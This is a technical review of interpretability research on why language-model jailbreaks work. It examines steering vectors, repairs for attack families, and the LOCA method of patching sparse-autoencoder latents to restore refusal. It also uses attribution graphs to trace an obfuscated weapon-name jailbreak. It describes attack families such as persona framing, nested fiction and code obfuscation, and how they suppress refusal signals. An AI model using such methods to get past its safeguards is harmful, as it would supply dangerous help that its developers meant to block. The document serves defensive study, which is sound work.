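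This sensitive part made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Steering with it alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of prompts, across 36 combinations of model, task and layer. Removing 5% of the squared length leaves the vector nearly identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of √0.95 ≈ 0.975. Yet vectors without the sensitive part did better than the originals in all 25 tests in which the models wrote full responses.

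If this account is right, a prompt can move the wrong way without having a different underlying mechanism. However, Azizi and colleagues also report that cleaning the vector barely changes its effect on the next token, which is where Braun measured the exceptions. The sensitive part may therefore explain why steering becomes unreliable over a long response, but it doesn't convincingly explain why Braun's vectors backfired on a third of questions.

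Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for differences between the prompts instead. The tasks were simple completions, such as sums, capital cities and the next item in a sequence, so the results bear on misbehaviour only by analogy. Billa measured five features of each prompt on which steering had failed, including its projection onto the steering direction and how strongly the output reacted to small random changes in the activation. A clustering algorithm then sorted the failures into types:

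| Type of failure | Share of failed prompts | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | negative projection onto the steering direction |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | same features as successful prompts, with the correct word ranked second to fifth |
| Unstable | 10–27% | small random changes have large effects |
| Low engagement | about 10% | small random changes have little effect, and the projection is small |

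The ranges cover three tasks. They are shares of the failures, so the 30% to 90% in the first row does not mean that most prompts point against the steering direction.

Billa interprets a negative projection as a sign that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, but the prompt might instead just start further from the target. Suppose steering adds 5 to the projection and works if the result is above 3. It would work on a prompt that starts at 1 and ends at 6, but not on one that starts at −4.8 and ends at 0.2. Adding 8 would work on both. The two prompts would count as different types of failure even though the same mechanism applied to both.

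The number of types is also uncertain. Billa tried two to five clusters and chose the number with the best silhouette score. For each prompt, this score compares the average distance a to its own cluster with the average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a = 2 and b = 4, the score is 0.5. Billa's scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, which indicates moderate separation. But the score is undefined for a single cluster, so the method would have found at least two types even if the failures had varied smoothly.

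### A few groups of jailbreaks

Sorting failures this way suggests that jailbreaks may fall into a few groups, each with its own explanation, which would put the explanations between the global and the local. A developer would then need several repairs, but not one for every prompt.

Chua and colleagues compared three attack families (persona framing, semantic rewriting and code obfuscation). These families are natural candidates for groups because they occupied separate regions of a plane whose axes are harmfulness and refusal. That separation is only descriptive, and a repair that worked on one group but failed on another would be stronger evidence for this grouping.

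Their fine-tuning method, HARC, which trains a model to activate the two directions together, partly provides such evidence. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after this training, and after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

| Attack family | Original model | After HARC | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic rewriting | 47.0% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
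| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Code obfuscation | 35.0% | 29.0% | 45.5% |

HARC nearly eliminated three families of attack but had little effect on code obfuscation. After training, the activations for prompts with persona framing and semantic rewriting moved towards the region of plain harmful requests, while those for obfuscated code stayed among the harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues explain that their method strengthens signals already present, and obfuscated code produced almost none.

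However, ordinary fine-tuning, which didn't use the two directions, also failed to repair code obfuscation. This could be because the training data contained nothing like obfuscated code. Training on pairs of better and worse responses, another standard method, reduced the success rate of code attacks to 15.7%, and combining it with HARC reduced the rate to 6.0%. Code obfuscation is harder to repair, but these results don't establish that it needs a separate kind of repair. Chua and colleagues didn't report how often persona framing succeeded after training, so repair is untested for one of the three proposed groups.

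Grouping jailbreaks by attack family also assumes that every prompt in a family works the same way, which may not be true. The alternative is to explain each jailbreak separately and see which explanations are alike.

### Clustering individual explanations

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used this approach on image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They were concerned with classifiers that give correct answers for the wrong reasons, a problem they named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.

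*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the steps of their method, spectral relevance analysis. It begins with a local explanation of each image, a heatmap of how much every pixel contributed to the prediction. It then builds a graph in which each heatmap is a point and each connection has a weight that falls with the distance d between two heatmaps. A common choice of weight is

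w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. With σ = 1, heatmaps at a distance of 0.5 have a weight of 0.88, and those at a distance of 3 have a weight of 0.01. Spectral clustering divides the graph where the connections are weakest, and it can find groups with irregular shapes.

The study's example uses handwritten zeros, half of them red and half white. A classifier could recognise the red ones by their colour but would have to recognise the white ones by their shape. A heatmap of a single image might reveal that the classifier used colour, and clustering the heatmaps of many images can show how many are affected. Unlike a global explanation, clustering does not assume that the classifier treats every zero the same way.

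For jailbreaks, a list of repair effects could replace the heatmap. In the toy model, each jailbreak's list records how much r rises when h and c are separately restored to their values on the plain request. Jailbreak A gives (2.5, 0) and B gives (0, 3), so they belong to different groups. C gives (2.5, 3) because it combines both causes at full strength, and D, which combines them more weakly, gives (1.5, 1). A clustering algorithm that puts every jailbreak in exactly one group fits C and D poorly, because each has both causes.

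### A test with held-out failures

A clustering algorithm will return groups whether or not they are useful, so researchers need to test the groups on new cases. A researcher could explain 100 successful jailbreaks, cluster the explanations, and build one repair for each group by averaging the repairs of its members. The researcher would then assign another 100 jailbreaks to the groups, apply each group's repair to its jailbreaks, and count how many the model now refuses. The researcher has to assign each jailbreak before trying any repair on it. Otherwise, a researcher with three groups could try all three repairs on each jailbreak and keep the one that works, which would give three groups an unfair advantage over one.

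The invented figures below show how many of the 100 new jailbreaks the repairs might fix in three different situations:

| Number of groups | One shared cause | Three causes | A different cause in nearly every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 58 | 30 |
| 2 | 90 | 71 | 34 |
| 3 | 89 | 84 | 37 |
| 5 | 88 | 83 | 41 |
| 10 | 85 | 78 | 44 |

If the jailbreaks share one cause, dividing them into groups doesn't increase the number of new jailbreaks repaired. If there are three causes, the number rises until there are three groups and then falls slightly, because smaller groups give less reliable repairs. If nearly every case is different, the number stays low however many groups there are, even if a repair made for each individual jailbreak nearly always works. The count has to use new jailbreaks because more groups will usually look better on the original 100, where 100 groups would give every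 jailbreak its own repair.

The researcher should also try each repair on the other groups. With three causes, the results might look like this:

| New jailbreaks | Fixed by repair 1 | Fixed by repair 2 | Fixed by repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (50 cases) | 45 | 8 | 5 |
| Group 2 (30 cases) | 6 | 27 | 4 |
| Group 3 (20 cases) | 3 | 2 | 12 |

Using each group's own repair fixes 84 of the 100 jailbreaks, while the best single repair fixes 54. If every repair had worked on every group, either the groups would have had no practical meaning or the repairs might have made the model refuse everything. Testing the repairs on disguised harmless requests would show which. Some overlap is expected even if the groups are real, because either repair works on a jailbreak like D. A jailbreak like C needs two repairs at once, so some of the 16 remaining failures may also need more than one. The result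 for group 3 is imprecise, since 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%.

Kirch and colleagues' results suggest a harder version of the test, in which the new jailbreaks all come from an attack family that wasn't used to form the groups. If the groups reflect mechanisms inside the model, many of the new jailbreaks should fit one of the groups. The repairs will mostly fail if the groups only reflect the style of the attacks, but they would also fail if the new family used a mechanism that none of the earlier attacks had used. To check for a new mechanism, the researcher could explain half of the new family's jailbreaks, build a fourth repair from them, and test it on the other half.

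## LOCA, a method for explaining one jailbreak at a time

Researchers need an explanation of each jailbreak before they can group jailbreaks by cause. Kumar and Ahuja designed LOCA to produce these explanations automatically. It compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused, and searches for a few changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that restore the refusal. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, six to eight changes were enough on average.

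### Why local, causal and minimal

Kumar and Ahuja want local explanations because they doubt that every jailbreak weakens the same concept. They cite a study by Andy Zou and others in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. A failure to recognise harm can't easily explain those cases, although the jailbreaks may have made the requests seem less harmful to the model without changing their label from harmful to harmless.

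Kumar and Ahuja also want explanations to be causal, so making the changes an explanation names must restore refusal. This requirement alone is too easy to meet. Copying the plain request's activation at the last token of the last layer always restores the original first word of the reply, because the model computes that word from this activation alone. But the copy contains thousands of numbers and does not explain what went wrong. They therefore ask for as few changes as possible, each along a direction that people can interpret, and cite psychological research on how few items people can hold in mind at once.

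### Two earlier searches for the latents behind refusal

LOCA builds on two methods for finding SAE latents in earlier layers that contribute to the refusal signal. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, asked how a small Gemma 2 model computes its refusal direction. They measured the projection onto that direction at layer 15 and calculated its gradient at layer 5, which shows how small changes to the layer 5 activations would raise or lower the projection. They ranked the layer 5 latents by how well their directions matched this gradient, summed over the prompt's tokens.

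They tried this on three harmless prompts they had written to be close to the border of refusal. The top latents included sexual content for a prompt about hugging someone, infectious disease for one about running an experiment with bacteria, and scams for one about getting paid by a client. Adding one of these latents at every prompt token made the model refuse, and the refusal usually matched the latent. With the infectious disease latent, for example, the model objected to experiments with a "potentially dangerous pathogen".

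These results show that several different concepts can trigger a refusal, but none of the three prompts was a jailbreak, so the results don't show which concept a jailbreak suppresses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily and that summing over tokens may hide which token matters.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did study jailbreaks, in the same Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer they kept the ten latents most similar to the refusal direction. From these they selected the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the first token of the reply. The resulting set is local if the effect is estimated on one prompt and global if it is averaged over many.

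Yeo and colleagues built a global set for each of seven categories of harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets, and these influenced refusal more than the latents specific to a category. They interpret the shared latents as representing refusal and the others as representing particular harms. Weakening the harm latents reduced the activity of the refusal latents by about half in both models, while weakening random latents reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This resembles the toy model, where recognised harm h raises the refusal signal r.

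Yeo and colleagues then compared jailbreaks with rewritten versions that made the harm explicit and that the model refused. The table shows how much less active each group of latents was in the jailbreak:

| Model | Refusal latents, successful jailbreaks | Refusal latents, failed jailbreaks | Harm latents, successful jailbreaks | Harm latents, failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 73% | 18% | 49% | 30% |
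| Llama 3.1 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The study of jailbreak vectors lacked this comparison of successes with failures. In both models, the refusal latents lost about four times as much activity when the jailbreak worked as when it failed. The harm latents lost far more activity in Gemma than in Llama, so a fall in recognised harm seems to explain more of the successful jailbreaks in Gemma. The shared refusal latents also overlapped by more than 60% with the latents selected for individual prompts. This suggests that different jailbreaks share much of the final step, even if they reach it in different ways.

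### How LOCA chooses a change

LOCA needs a plain request that the model refused and a jailbreak of the same request that the model answered. It works on one layer at a time.

LOCA first matches each token of the jailbreak to a token of the plain request. Both prompts begin with the same system text, which LOCA ignores because its activations are identical. Both end with the same template tokens, which LOCA pairs one to one. The user's text in between can differ in length and wording, so LOCA stretches or shrinks the plain request to the jailbreak's length. If the plain request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 30, LOCA uses each activation from the plain request three times. If the jailbreak has five tokens, LOCA skips half of the plain request's activations.

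The second step is to measure how far the model is from its original refusal. Generating a full response after every change would take too long, so LOCA looks only at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. If p₀(t) is the probability of token t after the plain request and p(t) is its probability after the jailbreak, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over t of p₀(t) × ln[p₀(t) / p(t)]

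It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the jailbreak makes the plain request's likely first tokens less probable.

The third step is to estimate what each possible change would do. A change consists of one token i and one SAE direction v. Let h be the jailbreak's activation at token i, h₀ the matching activation from the plain request, and g the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to h. The score is

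score(i, v) = (g · v) × ((h₀ − h) · v)

The first factor is how fast the KL divergence rises as the activation moves along v. The second is how far the activation has to move along v to match the plain request. Their product is a first-order estimate of the change in KL divergence, so the most negative score corresponds to the largest estimated decrease.

This shortcut makes the search feasible. In the paper's case study, the SAE has more than 125,000 latents and the jailbreak has over 600 tokens, so there are roughly 80 million possible changes. Testing each one separately would take roughly 80 million runs of the model, whereas one backward pass gives the gradient at every token.

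LOCA then patches the chosen token along the chosen direction, runs the rest of the model, and recalculates all the scores. It repeats this up to 20 times.

SAE directions are usually not at right angles, so a second patch on the same token can disturb the first. Suppose the jailbreak's activation is (0, 0) and the plain request's is (2, 1). Patching along (1, 0) gives (2, 0). If LOCA then patched along (0.6, 0.8) alone, the result would be (2.48, 0.64), which no longer matches the plain request along the first direction. LOCA instead copies everything in the space that the two directions span from the plain request. In two dimensions that is the whole activation, so the result is (2, 1).

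### One iteration with small numbers

Suppose a model's log-odds of beginning its reply with a refusal are

z = −2 + 4(a + b − ab) − 3c

Here a and b are the projections onto a harmful-request latent at two different tokens, and c is the projection onto a latent for requests about code. The term a + b − ab makes a and b redundant, because once one of them is 1, the other has no effect.

The plain request has a = 1, b = 0.9 and c = 0, so z = 2 and the probability of a refusal is 88%. The jailbreak has a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so z = −5 and the probability is 0.7%. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 4.05.

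When there are only two possible first tokens, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to z is the difference between the two refusal probabilities, 0.007 − 0.881 = −0.874. Multiplying this by the effect of each quantity on z gives the first factor of the score:

| Candidate | Gradient of KL | Change needed to match the plain request | Score | Score after patching a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
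| a | −3.50 | +1 | −3.50 | already patched |
| b | −3.50 | +0.9 | −3.15 | 0 |
| c | +2.62 | −1 | −2.62 | −1.84 |

LOCA patches a first, which raises z to −1 and the probability of a refusal to 27%. The KL divergence falls by 3.22, close to the predicted 3.50. The score for b is now zero because b no longer makes a difference. LOCA therefore patches c, which returns z to 2 and restores the refusal.

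A method that ranked the candidates only once would have patched a and b, leaving the probability of a refusal at 27%. The estimates aren't exact. The second patch had a predicted effect of −1.84 on the KL divergence, which was only 0.83 at that point and can't fall below zero. Patching b and c would also have restored the refusal, so LOCA's explanation here is not the only minimal one.

### Results on four models

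Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from the 35 attack methods collected by Kirch and colleagues. They set aside a fifth of the attempts for testing and kept those where an automatic grader judged that the model had refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. They always took the model's most probable token, so chance did not affect which jailbreaks succeeded.

| Model | Eligible test cases | Where LOCA generally restored refusal | Average number of patches |
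|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | early layers, with 100% from layer 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | by layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 222 | layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438, of which they used 140 | layer 36 onwards | 9 |

The number of cases behind the main results is unclear. The text gives the figures in the table, but the caption to the main results for Llama and Gemma 3 mentions 50 jailbreaks. If LOCA succeeded on all of 225 cases, its true success rate would probably be at least 98%, compared with at least 93% if it succeeded on all of 50. The 35 methods are also unevenly represented, because a method that rarely works on a model contributes few successful jailbreaks.

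Patching succeeded if the model's most probable first token matched the one it had given for the plain request. When 20 patches failed, Kumar and Ahuja recorded the number as 20. An average can therefore combine easy cases with failures. For example, if 90% of jailbreaks needed four patches and the rest never produced a refusal, the average would be 5.6.

The first token is an especially poor measure when a jailbreak controls how the reply begins. Some jailbreaks get the model to open with a refusal and then answer anyway. Others ask for a format whose first character matches the first word of a typical refusal. In 10.0% of successful jailbreaks on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma 2, the reply began with the same word as the reply to the plain request. LOCA has almost nothing to correct in these cases, and they may count as refusals before any patch. The problem occurs mostly with a few attack methods,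 so researchers can often predict it, but an evaluation that includes these cases will overstate how often LOCA works.

Kumar and Ahuja also used the grader to judge full responses to 50 of the Llama jailbreaks. At every layer tested, fewer jailbreaks still worked after LOCA's patches than after either baseline's. This supports the first-token results, but Kumar and Ahuja generated the full responses only after all 20 patches. The claim that six to eight changes restore refusal is therefore still based only on the first token, and some responses might turn harmful later if LOCA stopped after that many changes.

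### What the baselines and ablations test

The baselines, adapted from Lee and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues, generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. The original methods each make the same change at many tokens, so a limit of 20 token-latent pairs puts them at a disadvantage. Kumar and Ahuja let the adapted versions choose tokens by how far each activation had to move, but kept the gradient averaged over all tokens.

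Adapting the second method may have weakened it further. Yeo and colleagues found that their estimate of each latent's effect often picked out irrelevant latents unless they first restricted the search to latents similar to the refusal direction. The adapted version's formula does not include this restriction. The comparison shows that LOCA is much better than the baselines at finding a few changes for one jailbreak, which neither baseline was built to do. It is weaker evidence about how well the original methods identify what drives refusal.

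A test on Gemma 2 better isolates LOCA's own contributions by comparing it with two variants that ranked all the changes only once. One variant averaged the gradient over tokens, and the other used a separate gradient for each token. The full method, which also recalculates the scores after every patch, did better than both on all four measures. The order of the patches therefore matters, as expected if some changes are redundant or work only in combination.

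The first-order estimate was reasonably accurate. Across 28,000 patches on Llama, the predicted and actual changes in KL had a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors at layer 3. However, this comparison covers only the patches that LOCA chose, so it can't show how often a patch with a mediocre score would have worked better.

LOCA takes about seven seconds to explain a jailbreak, compared with two seconds for the baselines. Those seven seconds cover all 20 patches, and stopping as soon as the model refuses would take less time. At seven seconds each, explaining 10,000 jailbreaks would take about 19 hours, so computing time is not a major obstacle to studying many cases. Reading the explanations is much slower, and Kumar and Ahuja describe interpreting early-layer results on Llama as time-intensive and error-prone.

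### Early and late explanations

The layer strongly affects which tokens LOCA selects. At layer 3 of Llama, most patches fall on the user's text, with no clear preference for words or punctuation. At layer 15, LOCA favours the template tokens at the end and selects almost only punctuation, which here includes the template tokens. Gemma 2 follows a similar pattern. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the model determines whether to refuse from the user's text in early layers and then gathers the result at later tokens.

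This makes late explanations less informative than their success rate suggests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation copied at a late layer already includes the effects of everything that came before it. In the toy model with h, c and r, patching a late layer is like restoring r, which works whether the jailbreak lowered h or raised c. A perfect success rate with a few late patches may show only that LOCA can find where the model stores its decision. Early patches are more likely to reveal what led to the decision, but their latents are the hardest to interpret.

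LOCA also may not find the smallest possible set of patches, because it adds them one at a time and never tries removing an earlier one. Undoing the patches singly and in pairs after the model refuses would reveal any unnecessary ones.

### One jailbreak explained at two layers

Kumar and Ahuja illustrate the method with a jailbreak that gives Llama a special role and asks for help obtaining firearms illegally. They apply LOCA at layer 11 and again at layer 3.

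The table gives the KL divergence after each patch. The last column roughly estimates the probability that the reply begins with the original refusal's first token. The estimate is e^(−KL), which assumes that the model was nearly certain of this token on the plain request.

| Layer | Token patched | Latent, by the texts that activate it | Change in projection | KL after the patch | Approximate probability |
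|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | template | harmful chat requests of many kinds | +1.50 | 0.77 | 46% |
| 11 | punctuation | requests to write code | −1.48 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 3 | part of a word | generic text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 | 2% |
| 3 | template | newsletters, cookies and logging in | −0.39 | 2.71 | 7% |
| 3 | punctuation | full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 | 37% |
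| 3 | punctuation | the same latent, at another token | −1.20 | 0.77 | 46% |
| 3 | template | harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 | 67% |

The approximation agrees with what the model did. At both layers, it refused only after the patch that took the probability above 50%.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that, at layer 11, the jailbreak worked by suppressing a concept associated with harmful requests and by making the prompt seem like a harmless request for code. The first patch fits a global explanation just as well. Its latent responds to violence, sexual content and illegal acts, so it is a general signal of harm, not specific to firearms or this attack. Only the second patch suggests something particular to this jailbreak.

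The first patch did not restore refusal by itself, so LOCA then needed the second. Kumar and Ahuja do not report the effect of the second patch alone. If it also fails alone, the two causes combine as in jailbreak C of the toy model. If it succeeds, the harm latent isn't needed, and the second patch alone would be a shorter but less global explanation.

The explanation at layer 3 is much harder to read. One latent has no clear meaning, and those for newsletters and chemical companies have no obvious connection to the request. Kumar and Ahuja interpret most of the patches as reducing harmless concepts, which they take as evidence that the jailbreak succeeded by strengthening those concepts. But most of an SAE's latents have nothing to do with harm, so lowering a random latent would usually count as reducing a harmless concept too. Kumar and Ahuja's patches would need to be compared with patches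 to random latents before they could support this account of the jailbreak.

The final patch makes the model refuse, even though the latent it raises is labeled as associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misinterpreted this latent. They took their example from Llama because its explanations need only a few patches. They also found Llama much easier to interpret than Gemma 2, so explanations for other models may well be harder to follow.

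### Why a latent's name may mislead

Part of the difficulty is that people name an SAE latent from texts that make it active, but LOCA changes the activation's projection onto the latent's output direction, which is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. The SAE uses one set of weights to determine whether a latent is active and another for its output direction. An activation can have a large projection onto the output direction even when the latent is inactive, because that direction overlaps with those of other latents. The label would then describe something absent from both prompts.

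The labels are also uncertain. Language models write many of them automatically, and *DECODE* (2026) notes that these descriptions are prone to misrepresenting what the latent does.

Another problem is that the list of latents depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that were identical except for their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. LOCA could therefore list different causes for the same jailbreak if it used a different SAE.

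The overlap may be greater among latents that matter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found that latents which reappear in independently trained SAEs carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. Those that don't reappear have little effect individually and often respond to superficial features of the text. Researchers could therefore check an explanation by running LOCA with several SAEs. If a harmful-request latent turns up with several of them but the chemical-company latent with only one, the harmful-request latent is the better candidate for a real cause.

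### Random matching and unrelated requests

LOCA's results leave it unclear what the patches copy from the plain request. When Kumar and Ahuja paired the jailbreak's tokens with random tokens from the plain request, LOCA worked about as well on Llama as it did with the original pairing. Pairing tokens with similar activations also made little difference.

This is unsurprising in the middle layers, where LOCA mostly patches template tokens, which the random scheme still paired one to one. It's more puzzling in early layers, where most patches fall on the user's text. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that nearly all the words of the plain request carry the same safety information, so it doesn't matter which one LOCA copies from.

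If that is right, the useful part of the patch may be a general signal that the request is harmful, not the meaning of a particular word. A patch from a different request could then work too. To test this, a researcher could explain a jailbreak about weapons using activations from a refused request about fraud. If the same number of patches restored the refusal, the explanation would depend little on the particular request. Patches from a harmless request would be a useful control, because they shouldn't restore refusal. The paper reports neither test.

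### Restoring refusal by a route the jailbreak never used

LOCA patches only from the refused request into the jailbreak. Its successes therefore show that the changes are enough to restore refusal, but they don't show that the jailbreak worked by making the opposite changes.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a patch along one direction can mislead even when it copies real values. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the plain request and the jailbreak, but no later part of the model uses it. The second affects refusal, but the jailbreak didn't change it. The activation is (2, 0) on the plain request and (0, 0) on the jailbreak. Patching along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) changes the jailbreak's activation to (1, 1). The second number was 0 on both prompts but is now 1, which may be enough to restore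 refusal.

The patch would then have worked through what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but did not contribute to the difference between the prompts. The example also shows a limit to Kumar and Ahuja's argument that patching keeps activations within their normal range. The projection onto the chosen direction comes from a real prompt, but neither prompt produced the resulting activation, (1, 1).

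Makelov and colleagues found this illusion mainly inside MLP layers and argue that patches on the residual stream, which LOCA uses, are less prone to it. But LOCA selects from millions of possible changes based on their effect on the output, which creates a related problem.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studied methods that learn which part of an activation to copy. Copying only that part often changed the output more than copying the whole activation. This happens because, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. If one part raises the log-odds of refusal by 5 and the rest lowers them by 2, copying everything raises them by 3. A method that looks for the largest effect will copy the first part and leave out the second, which normally counteracts it.

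Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappeared when they trained for a particular target instead of the largest possible effect. LOCA's objective is safer in this way because the KL divergence is lowest when the jailbreak produces the same probabilities as the plain request. But each step still selects the largest predicted improvement. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test LOCA, and its directions come from an SAE trained for another purpose, so the size of the excess in LOCA is unknown. Copying the whole activation at each token LOCA selects would provide a comparison. If changing a single direction restored refusal but copying the whole activation did not, that direction would be unlikely to be what the jailbreak had changed.

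Even a latent that the jailbreak did suppress may not be where the failure began. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) reports that during jailbreaks other active latents inhibit those that support refusal, so restoring a latent does not reveal what suppressed it.

### Two missing comparisons with a global explanation

Kumar and Ahuja contrast LOCA's six to eight patches with steering along the refusal direction, which changes the activation at every token of the prompt, often 50 to 200 tokens. We can learn little from this comparison about which explanation is better. LOCA chooses its tokens, directions and amounts separately for each jailbreak and can use the refused request to do so, whereas the refusal direction is fixed in advance. The researchers who steered with it also weren't trying to use as few tokens as possible.

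A fair test, which the paper does not include, would give the global direction the same advantages. For each jailbreak, a researcher could reset the projection onto the refusal or harmfulness direction to its value on the plain request, at the tokens LOCA selected, and count the refusals. If this restored refusal on 220 of the 225 Llama jailbreaks, LOCA's lists of latents might only be different descriptions of one shared change. If it restored refusal on 100, the other 125 would be good places to look for separate causes.

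The paper also doesn't measure how much the explanations differ from one jailbreak to another. It describes one explanation in detail and reports averages for the rest. If jailbreaks have different causes, the latents LOCA selects should vary with the attack and the kind of request. Researchers could test this by taking the latents chosen for one jailbreak and restoring them in another, using the values from the second jailbreak's own plain request. They would also need to explain each jailbreak with two different SAEs, because some variation would appear even if the causes were identical. So far, LOCA shows only that a small repair fitted to one jailbreak is usually possible, which would be true whether or not the causes were shared.

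The closest evidence from a global method suggests that jailbreaks share a substantial component. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) also compared harmful requests with jailbreaks of the same requests and looked for SAE latents that had changed. But it averaged the changes over 2,020 pairs, drawn from five attacks that wrap a request in a template, to get one fixed correction for each model. The corrections also made four models safer against other attacks, including ones that rewrite the request entirely. Although each correction was derived from SAE latents, applying it amounts to adding a single vector to the model's activations.

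As with other steering results, the correction may simply push the model towards refusal. The models also followed ordinary instructions less well as they became safer. Before ranking the latents, Assogba and colleagues discarded any that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, because they thought such changes probably reflected the style of the templates. This filter could also remove a cause shared by every jailbreak, since that cause would change in nearly every pair, though the filter is a sensible precaution for a defence.

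The number of latents needed, however, is weak evidence that jailbreaks do not all depend on the same few latents. If they did, a fixed correction should not need many, but it often needed tens or hundreds to work well, whereas LOCA usually needed about ten changes or fewer. LOCA may also need fewer because it can adjust the size of each change to the case and only has to fix the first token, while the fixed correction has to work over whole responses. Both studies used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could test the two methods on the same jailbreaks and count how many of the fixed correction's failures LOCA can repair.

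## Tracing single failures with attribution graphs and incident investigations

LOCA's patches show where a small change restores refusal, but not how the jailbreak produced the difference or how one latent affects another. Attribution graphs are meant to trace these steps, from the words of one prompt through the model's latents to one token of its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model from Anthropic, and follows one jailbreak through the model's entire answer.

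### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. It starts with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but imitates the output of the model's MLPs, using a few active latents in place of thousands of neurons. In the version they used, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

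aₗ = φ(Eₗxₗ), ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ lists the activations of that layer's latents, and ŷₗ is the approximation of the MLP's output. Training sets the matrices E and D. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents.

When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most probable next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. They therefore build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values in the real run. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

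With attention fixed, the input to each latent is a simple sum. The contribution of latent s to latent t is the activity of s times the weight between them:

A = aₛ × wₛₜ

Suppose a harmful-request latent receives input from three sources. A weapon latent with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2, an instructions latent with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.5, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total input is 2. The weapon latent supplies 60% of it, and the 15% from the error node is unexplained.

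Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so researchers next prune the graph. An algorithm works back from the output token and multiplies the shares along each path. If the weapon latent supplies 60% of the input to the harmful-request latent, which in turn supplies half the input to the first word of a refusal, the weapon latent's share along that path is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The algorithm keeps the nodes with the most total influence across all paths. In one example, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score, roughly the share of important inputs that the graph accounts for, from 0.87 to 0.70. Researchers then group latents with related meanings by hand.

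An attribution graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing latents in the real model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin, and the graph shows a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt, the answer changed to Sacramento. More generally, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second latent of ablating the first. But the copy of the model used to build the graph responds less like the real model in layers further from a change, so longer paths are less trustworthy.

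Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They published only successes, which they call a biased sample, and say that even these explanations capture a small fraction of what the model does.

### A jailbreak that changes as the answer unfolds

The jailbreak is a form of obfuscation that hides the name of a weapon so that the model has to assemble the word itself. Haiku writes the word, gives one sentence of information, and then refuses to continue.

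When a user asks plainly, latents for the weapon and for making things activate latents for making that weapon. These activate harmful-request latents, which produce the first word of a refusal. The graphs for the jailbreak suggest a different sequence:

1. Separate groups of latents each supply part of the hidden word. No latent represents the whole word before the model writes it, so the harmful-request latents have nothing to respond to.
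2. Once the word is in the response, latents for the weapon and for a request for instructions are both active, but the model does not combine them. Two latents related to harmful requests or refusal reach only about 30% and 10% of their activity on the plain request.
3. The model begins its answer by restating the request. Latents for making the weapon now reach about 80% of their usual activity, but the model is in the middle of a sentence, and finishing it is more probable than breaking off.
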